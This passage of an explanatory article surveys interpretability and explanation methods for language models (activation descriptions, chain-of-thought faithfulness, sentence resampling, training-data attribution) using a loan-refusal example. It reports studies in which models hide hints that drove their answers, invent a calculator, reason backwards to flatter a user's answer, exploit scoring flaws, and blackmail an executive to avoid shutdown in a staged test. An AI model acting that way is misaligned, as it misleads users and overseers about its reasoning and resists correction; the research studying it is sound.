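In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a calculation whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later drew on that result. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers thought the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported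 the idea that the model had used its own earlier result. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original question and outweighed a feature for the tool's 92.

The researchers can also edit a description to change what the model writes. Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". In the description, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, though some of the new lines were garbled. The description had therefore picked up something that affected the rhyme.

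An NLA requires much more computation than a lens. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### When the describing model invents the answer

A verbalizer is a language model trained to write plausible text, so its descriptions may include information that isn't in the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLA descriptions with the texts that produced the activations, a substantial share of the claims were false. For example, one description of a passage on Korean history cited a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens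 were true more often than those that didn't. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and check them with other methods.

That check covers only claims about the text. If a description of the bus driver's application includes the claim that she missed two payments, the analyst can see from the application that this is wrong, but there is nothing to compare with a claim that the model considers her unreliable.

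A good reconstruction score doesn't show that a description is faithful. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that users treat the score as their main test of a description, although nothing in the training objective forces descriptions to be faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more in aggregate than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the test doesn't depend on explanation at all, since a description can identify an activation without explaining it. For instance, a verbalizer could copy out the prompt. The reconstructor consists of the original model's earlier layers, so it could recalculate much of the activation from the copied text. NLA descriptions do sometimes quote the prompt word for word. Fraser-Taliente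 and colleagues say that complete copying is impossible in their training because the texts are longer than the descriptions, but a short loan application would fit within a description.

Activation oracles have a similar problem, because their answers may reveal nothing about the model beyond what it had read. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests this by training a separate model to recover the input text from an activation, then having another language model answer questions using only the recovered text. If that language model does as well as the verbalizer, the verbalizer's answers need not reveal anything more about the model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this possibility makes oracles hard to evaluate.

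One way around this is to ask about facts that are in the model but not in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the invented biographies of 100 people, then gave them only a name and asked an oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The oracles therefore got some information from the activations, but most of their answers were wrong.

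Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in its scoring system. With an NLA, the agents could identify this as the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing the training data, which they could not do reliably with earlier tools. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so its own weights contained some information about the planted behaviour. Its descriptions may have drawn on that information instead of the activation.

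In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing ran further tests on Qwen3-8B (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*). They asked the model to estimate a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself. The descriptions therefore provided information that the model didn't report when asked directly.

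They also reduced invention by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. This made the checkable claims considerably more accurate when they did it only during a short final stage of training, but the descriptions became vague when they did it throughout. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that ordinary NLA training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more and more unsupported details. In Anthropic's NLAs, by contrast, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Chen trained the verbalizer to convey a range of activations compatible with a description, instead of a single one, which kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in invented details.

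Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests comes closest to the question of why a model gave an answer. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the square and reran the question to see whether the square had caused the error. A second model then judged from the NLA description alone whether it had. Performance on this test improved during the first 100 rounds of training but not after that, and none of the changes meant to improve the method clearly helped.

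Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether changing the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. The lender's analyst would still have to change the missed payment line in the bus driver's application and run the model again to find out whether it caused the refusal.

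## The reasons the model itself writes down

The lender could also ask the model why it refused the bus driver. The model would reply in ordinary sentences, this would cost almost nothing, and the lender wouldn't need access to the model's parameters. Many researchers already treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used such reasoning and estimated that 244 of them presented it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in medicine, at 16 of 42 papers.

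### Before the answer or after it

If the lender's model prints REFUSE and someone then asks why, the model writes its explanation after the answer. The explanation may describe the cause correctly, but it can't be part of it. A chain of thought is reasoning the model writes before its answer, so a sentence in it such as "she missed a payment last spring" becomes part of the input from which the model computes REFUSE.

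That sentence may or may not have contributed to the refusal. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites work with probes on activations, in which models settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning. A simple check is to replace the whole chain of reasoning with three dots and see whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, did this for cases where three small models had switched to an answer suggested in the prompt without mentioning the suggestion. When the suggestion came from a "Stanford professor", removing the reasoning changed the answer in about 20–40% of cases for one model and mostly in fewer than 20% for the other two. In the remaining cases the answer stayed the same, so it didn't depend on the written reasoning.

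Models can also do useful calculation that never appears in the text. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that meaningless filler tokens raised the accuracy of many frontier models on simple tasks by up to 13 percentage points.

A model's later explanation of its output can omit reasoning that is visible in its thinking text. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' thinking text, such as one telling a model to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The inserted reasoning shaped the output, but the models didn't acknowledge this in their later explanations.

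### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues compared an explanation of this kind with their attribution graph for 36 + 59, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku combines an estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. The two routes have these steps:

- On the approximate route, features for adding a number near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This activates "the sum is near 92".
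- On the last-digit route, a feature for a number ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This activates "the sum ends in 5".

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They had computed the graph for this same conversation, so the conversational setting had not made the model switch to the school method.

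Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through training that adjusted its parameters, and nothing required the explanation to match the method. A reader could not have noticed the mismatch from the reply, because carrying the 1 is a correct method that gives the correct sum.

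The same team used graphs to check three chains of thought. For the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it would use the square root of 64, and the graph showed that it did. For the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but the method could have missed one. In the third case, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4 by hand. The model worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine.

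When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning about the cosine changed to reach the new number. In the square root problem, the model kept calculating 8 whatever the user suggested. The researchers knew what to look for in all three cases, but an auditor reading an ordinary loan decision would not.

### Hints that change the answer

Most tests of written reasoning don't look inside the model. Researchers plant a hint in the prompt, find the cases where it changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In the lending case, an employee might add a note to an application: "I'd turn this one down." If the model answers APPROVE without the note and REFUSE with it, a chain of thought that discusses only the missed payment has left out something that decided the outcome. The usual measure is

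disclosure rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all changed answers

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they built biases into prompts, for example by arranging the answers to the worked examples in a pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. The models followed these cues but gave other reasons for their answers.

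In 2025, Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. It added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. One was an expert's opinion, another was metadata that listed the answer, and another was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the solution. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a chain's length is not evidence that it includes everything that influenced the answer.

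Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. There were 41,832 runs, enough for each model to answer every question once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Disclosure was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%), followed by hints that gave someone's opinion (53.9%). The employee's note is a hint of the second kind.

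These percentages depend on what counts as a mention. Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave an opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to be explained by the choice of classifier.

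In a simpler count of keywords, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but about 28.6% of the final answers. A lender that stores only the answer and its short justification would lose most of the disclosures. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Hints that arrive through a tool

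These experiments put the hint alongside the user's question. An AI agent also reads emails, documents and search results, and may pick up a preference from them. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested this in August 2026 on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6.

The questions had no single right answer. In one, the model had to advise on a county vote about resettling Afghan refugees. The cue revealed what the user would like to hear, either in a plain summary ("explicit") or in raw material such as emails or browsing history ("implicit"). It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The researchers asked for more than a mention of the cue: the reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to it. They then calculated

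unreported following = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and the decision to follow it appears in the reasoning for 60% of those, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the cue with no mention of that decision.

All 15 models stated the decision to follow a cue less often when the cue came through a tool than when the same words were in the user's message. They followed cues without reporting it 3 to 21 percentage points more often when the cues were in tool results. They also stated the decision less often for implicit cues than for explicit ones. A lender's agent that looks up an applicant's correspondence would receive a colleague's opinion as a tool result.

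Instructing the models to name the source of every piece of information didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message. Telling the models that a system was monitoring their reasoning made little difference.

Some of the unreported cases may be coincidences. Each scenario had cues for both sides, so an answer that ignored the cue could still match it. The researchers counted only cases in which the same model took no firm side without a cue, which makes coincidences rarer but doesn't rule them out. The comparison between the two locations is more reliable because the cue was worded identically in both.

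### Incomplete reasoning and false reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false, since any readable account omits most of the model's operations. To test this, they drew 128 samples per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 90% with 16 samples, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares, extra samples made almost no difference. They accept that these omissions look like real failures to disclose.

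The 90% figure offers limited reassurance because it could hold even if most individual explanations left out the hint. If each sample independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 samples would contain at least one mention 89% of the time. The bus driver would receive only one explanation, which in this example would leave out the employee's note about seven times out of eight.

Their stronger evidence comes from training the model to forget, one at a time, the reasoning steps in chains that had failed the hint test. For Llama 3.2 3B, forgetting at least one of these steps changed the answer in at least half of the chains they could examine. So a chain can leave out the hint and still contain steps the model relies on.

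*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that Anthropic's hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. METR expected a different result when a model needs its chain of thought as a scratchpad. Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles hidden in emails. The answers were whole numbers instead of options A to D, so a model was unlikely to guess them.

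In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, because a model would pass if it wrote out the clue's arithmetic in full but said it had seen the numbers in a dream. The models did not reliably admit using the clue, even when it was complex. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

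METR then gave another model the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had solved the problem itself. This detector correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did nearly as well with the simplest clues. Gema and colleagues got much weaker results when they asked a model to detect answers tailored to a user's preference. The model scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and reading the chain of thought raised its score by at most 0.02.

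The difference may come from the tasks. A hard mathematics problem needs a derivation, so an answer without one is suspicious. But a model can refuse a loan without a derivation, and it can easily use an employee's one-line opinion without writing anything down. METR's results are therefore less relevant to the bus driver's case than the hint experiments. They would matter more if the model had to work out from her accounts whether she could afford the repayments.

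### Using an explanation to predict other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test explanations by whether they help someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of people and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign. Each model also explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first one's answer about a similar person who differed in at most two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

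gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, all 18 models had gains, from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were more capable. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks. Larger models did better in the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

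In 5–15% of cases, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one of these, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. The model drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers exchanged the men and women, it swerved into the men. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have missed that sex affected the decision. Such cases were not typical of the misleading explanations, however. When the task was to predict someone's income, changes in education and occupation were most associated with misleading explanations, while changes in sex or race made no difference.

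An explanation can do well on this test and still describe the wrong steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation "I carried the 1" lets a reader correctly predict its answers to many other sums, although the model does not add that way. A good prediction may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision, but an engineer looking for a fault also needs the correct steps.

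The lender can also ask for an explanation that is easy to check. It could tell the model to edit the bus driver's application just enough to get an approval, then run the model on the edited version. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures how often such edits change the model's answer. That rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the edits stayed close to the original text. An edit that works gives the applicant one way to get a different answer, but it doesn't establish that the edited detail caused the refusal, since a much higher income might win approval even if missed payments were the cause.

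### Which sentence changed the answer

A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, and an explanation that quotes all of it is hardly an explanation. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, look for the sentences that mattered most. They do this by restarting the model in the middle of its reasoning:

1. They keep the reasoning up to a chosen sentence, include that sentence, and let the model finish 100 times.
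2. They cut the reasoning just before the sentence and let the model finish another 100 times, so that it writes something else in that place.
3. They discard the runs in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
4. They compare the final answers from the two sets.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If p(a) is the probability of answer a with the sentence and p′(a) its probability without it,

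importance = sum over answers a of p′(a) × ln[p′(a) / p(a)]

Suppose the lender's model writes "A recent missed payment suggests she is unreliable." It refuses her in 90% of runs with this sentence and in 50% when a different sentence replaces it. The sentence's importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. If the refusal rate with the replacement were 88%, the importance would be 0.002.

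Bogdan and colleagues tried this on 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted five digits of four bits each, giving 20 bits, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Its thirteenth sentence proposed converting the number to decimal first, which sharply raised its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19. An older test, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, did not detect this effect because the model had not yet done the conversion.

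Across the 20 solutions, sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt had more effect than sentences that carried out calculations. The calculations mostly follow from the plan.

A deleted idea can come back a few sentences later, so in *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling until the idea was absent from the rest of the reasoning. They applied this to a staged scenario in which models blackmail an executive, apparently to avoid being shut down. Permanently removing statements that the model's survival came before other ethical considerations had almost no effect on what the models did (an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003 in all four models tested), although a reader would naturally have taken self-preservation as the motive. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more.

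The same work offers an explanation of how a hint can affect an answer without being mentioned. Macar and colleagues took 40 chains of thought in which a model had followed a wrong hint without mentioning it, copied the opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. With a hint, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often. If the employee's note influenced the bus driver's refusal in this way, no single sentence would reveal it.

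Replacement sentences have to be ones the model might have written. When the researchers inserted handwritten sentences against blackmail, the outcome barely changed. Resampled sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail. Older experiments that edited reasoning by hand may therefore have underestimated how much the reasoning matters.

### Thousands of tokens and whole agent runs

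Sentence-level effects can be measured in reasoning as long as the mathematics solutions, which averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. With 100 restarts at every sentence, and about half the solution left to write on average, analyzing one solution means generating roughly 30 million tokens. The method also requires answers that vary, because if a model refused an applicant in every run, no single sentence would appear to matter. Bogdan and colleagues therefore chose problems the model got right 25–75% of the time. They also note that a sentence can look unimportant when several others would each have led to the same result.

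An agent that works for hours is even harder to study this way. The blackmail experiments examine one response in a staged setting, and Gema and colleagues' transcripts contain a single tool call that the researchers wrote in advance. To restart a longer run from the middle, someone would have to restore everything the agent had changed to its state at that point. If the lender's agent had already emailed the applicant and updated her file, each of the 100 continuations would need its own copy of the mailbox and the database.

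Resampling does not examine the model's internal computation. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) does, by building an attribution graph for each step of a chain written by Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier, rather than a person, then predicts whether the step is wrong from summary numbers about the graph, such as how many features are active and how densely they are connected.

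The first two columns of figures give the chance, in percent, that the method ranks a wrong step as more suspicious than a correct one. The last two give the share of correct steps it flags when set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Task | Ranking: graphs | Ranking: best other method | False alarms: graphs | False alarms: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79% | 88% |
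| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37% | 63% |
| School word problems | 70.2 | 62.6 | 80% | 86% |

The graphs contain information that the other methods miss, but on word problems the classifier would still flag four out of five correct steps. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57.0 on word problems, which is close to guessing, so each kind of task needs its own examples of errors. The lender would need examples of loan reasoning with every wrong step marked.

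In one case the researchers could explain an error from the graph. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly got 14 for the inner sum, then multiplied by 7 too early. The graph for that step contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to 0, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147. They think the method takes too many resources for routine checking. It also tests only whether a step is correct, not whether the model relied on it.

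### Training a model to describe itself

If models learn to explain by imitating people, better training might produce better explanations. But according to Young, Anthropic found that rewarding only correct answers improved disclosure modestly and then stopped helping. When a model learned in training to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) studies training on explanations that software can check. The model lists the words that mattered to its answer, blacks them out, or edits the text so that its answer should change. Running the model on the blacked-out or edited text tests whether the answer changes. This training rewards a model for finding changes that alter its answer, which it could learn to do without describing how it reached the original one.

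*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers in training. The researchers trained models to describe what their features represent, what happens when someone alters their internal activations, and how particular input tokens influence their output. Tens of thousands of examples were enough for the models to answer some new questions of these kinds. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than another model trained to explain it, even when the other model was considerably more capable.

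The quality of such explanations depends on the experiments behind them. Ameisen and colleagues first gave a feature for adding 6 and 9 the mistaken label "the sum ends in 5", and a model trained on that label would learn to repeat the mistake. Questions about input tokens are safer because the correct answer comes from changing the prompt and recording the output. A lender could train its model on many such tests and then ask whether the missed payment changed the bus driver's result, but rerunning her application without that line would be a more direct check.

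## Tracing an output back to training data

Rerunning the bus driver's application without the missed payment can show that the line mattered, but not where the model learned to treat it as a reason to refuse. Researchers use training data attribution to look for the texts that taught the model this, which usually means texts whose absence from the training data would have changed the output.

### Retraining without each text

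The most direct test is to train the model again without one text, z, and compare the results:

effect of z = f with all the training texts − f without z

As before, f is the quantity to explain, such as the logit difference. If the lender's model has a logit difference of 1.6 and a copy trained without a particular guide to credit scoring has 1.5, the guide's effect on f is 0.1.

Testing each text takes a separate training run. OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about 3.2 billion documents (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025), so testing them all would take about 3.2 billion runs. Even checking a sample of attributions takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, reports about 5,700 GPU-hours of retraining for this purpose.

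This test has some problems that more computing power would not solve. Suppose 500 texts each teach the model that a missed payment is a reason to refuse, and any one of them is enough to teach it. Removing a single text changes nothing, so all 500 score 0. Leave-one-out gave 0 to both phrases in the application for the same reason, since either was enough for a refusal. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that ranking texts one by one ignores such interactions. Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same texts produce different models, and that difference can hide the effect of removing one text.

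### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of a text without retraining. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive it roughly as follows:

1. Training looks for the parameters θ* that give the lowest average loss over N texts. The loss L(z) measures how badly the model predicts text z.
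2. Suppose z gets slightly more weight in that average. It pulls the parameters in the direction that lowers its own loss, which is −∇L(z).
3. The other texts resist this pull, most strongly in directions where the average loss curves steeply upwards. Dividing the pull by the curvature gives the shift in the parameters, −H⁻¹∇L(z). H is the Hessian, a table of these curvatures.
4. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the output shows how much the output changes.

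The result is

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Adding a second copy of z changes f by about this amount divided by N, and removing z changes f by about the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, the logit difference rises by 2 per unit of the parameter, the loss on z falls by 0.5 per unit, and the curvature is 4. The influence is then −2 × (1/4) × (−0.5) = 0.25. With 1,000 training texts, a second copy of z would raise the logit difference by about 0.00025.

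For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues made the calculation possible with several simplifications:

- They treated the layers as unrelated to one another and used a compact approximation of the curvature within each layer, called EK-FAC.
- They included only the parameters of the MLPs.
- They searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens for most of their analyses, which was only a fraction of the training text.

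The formula also assumes that training reached a single lowest point, but in practice developers stop earlier. Grosse and colleagues therefore used a modified curvature. With this change, their scores estimate what would happen if the finished model trained a little more on z while a penalty kept its parameters and predictions close to their current values. They checked the scores against this quantity, not against retraining from the beginning.

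### What the top-ranked texts looked like in 2023

Grosse and colleagues studied four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant replies that it would prefer to "continue existing and learning".

For the smallest model, the top-ranked passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this reply but had little to do with its meaning. One was about the Church of England in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passage came from a story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert. These passages shared few words with the reply but had a similar theme, which suggests that the larger model drew on more abstract similarities.

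No single passage came close to accounting for an output. An influence of 1 on their scale means that one more copy of the passage would make the whole output e times (about 2.7 times) as likely. In the 52-billion-parameter model, no passage scored above 1 for any of the eight prompts they plotted, and scores above 0.1 were rare. For "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the top passage they show scored 0.055, so another copy would make the output about 6% more likely.

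Passages had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. By this pattern, "he missed a payment, so the bank refused him" could influence the bus driver's refusal, while "the bank refused him because he missed a payment" would have almost no influence.

### Matching the wording

OLMoTrace searches the training data for wording identical to the model's response, without testing whether that data caused the response. Liu and colleagues sorted the training text of the OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens, into an index that works like an alphabetical list of phrases. The system finds the longest passages in each response that occur word for word in the training data and keeps those made of the rarest words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how many words they share with the conversation. The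 search took about 4.5 seconds for responses averaging 458 tokens.

When a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", a user could open training documents containing the same words and judge whether the source was reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output. The model might have written the same sentence without that document, because other documents also contained the fact.

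The search can also miss a real source if the model has reworded it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in copied code broke long matches into short fragments that many documents share, so the real source no longer ranked first. In the lender's case, a search for the word REFUSE alone would match many documents unrelated to loans.

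### Testing attributions by retraining

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attributed this to errors in approximating the curvature of the loss and uncertainty about whether training had converged. They also argued that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour.

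Most newer methods report a linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove many random subsets of the training data and retrain the model each time. They predict the effect of each removal by adding up the scores of the removed texts, then calculate

score = rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in f

A perfect method would score 1.

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) reported that their method, *STRIDE*, scored highest in their comparison of methods for tracing outputs to data from pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from general text. STRIDE trains 1,000 small add-ons that adjust the model's activations without changing its parameters. Each add-on imitates the effect of extra training on one subset of the data, and each text belongs to ten subsets. To explain an output, STRIDE applies each add-on in turn and looks for a small set of texts that could account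 for the pattern of changes.

| Method | 286M parameters | 537M | 897M | 1.38B | Hours for the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 9.9 |
| AirRep (learned text similarity) | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | not feasible | 116 (estimated) |
| LoGra (influence function) | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52 (estimated) |
| GTE (general text similarity) | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3.0 |
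| TF-IDF (shared words) | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 8.3 |

Even the best of these scores are low. A correlation of 0.167 accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ranks. In a second test, Dagli and colleagues gave the models one more training step on the top-ranked texts. Compared with a step on random texts, this changed the log-probability of the output by at most 0.0125 per token, in either direction. The introduction to *STRIDE* describes the add-ons as fitted to actual retraining, but the training procedure in its method section uses no retrained models. The retraining test is therefore the main evidence that the add-ons capture the effects of training.

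With scores this low, a striking result for a single output is hard to interpret. OLMo-2-7B continued "When humans try to shut me down, I will" with "not be shut down", and STRIDE traced this to advice for federal contractors during a US government shutdown. The model may have learned the phrase from such texts, or STRIDE may have matched the texts on a shared word.

Scores were mostly higher for fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of examples. STRIDE scored between 0.16 and 0.40 on four datasets, and AirRep scored higher on two of them, with a best score of 0.46.

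Dagli and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the source. They fine-tuned a small model on text that included 100 copies of each selected mathematics problem, after which it solved most of them. In one version with 45 copied problems, LoGra ranked the copied text near the top for 15 problems and near the bottom for 12, as if training on those 12 had made the model worse at them. The other 18 had scores near zero. A ready-made version of AirRep found about 92% of the copies across nine such models, but it did so about as often for problems the model had not memorised, which means it was only detecting identical text, as OLMoTrace does.

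### Finding the important words in a document

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, looked for the cause of such failures. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. A method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the true sources when there was one document per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. For another method, EK-FAC, the share fell from 70% to 45%. A simple keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

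Yu and colleagues found that only a few words in each document carried the evidence, and that averaging over the whole document drowned them out. The usual loss made this worse, because

gradient of usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of log-odds loss

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct word. Once the model has learned a fact well enough to predict its key word with 99% confidence, that word's gradient shrinks to 1% of the log-odds version. Switching to the log-odds loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of sources recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

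Yu and colleagues then tested their changes on an older benchmark, described in *TRAK* (2023), of facts that a model gets right only after fine-tuning on a set of abstracts. They removed the highest-ranked texts and retrained the model. Factual accuracy fell by up to 30% with EK-FAC's original ranking and by up to 46% with the improved one. For TRAK, the log-odds loss alone increased the drop from 8% to 40%. These methods can therefore find groups of texts that affect a model's factual answers, at least when the model learned the facts during fine-tuning.

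Pretraining is a harder case. In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained pairs of small models, one on all the data and one without any sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. This confirmed that the model had learned the pattern or fact from those sentences. The texts with the highest influence scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. The paper also cites a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 top-ranked in only 30–55% of cases.

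### Working backwards through the whole training run

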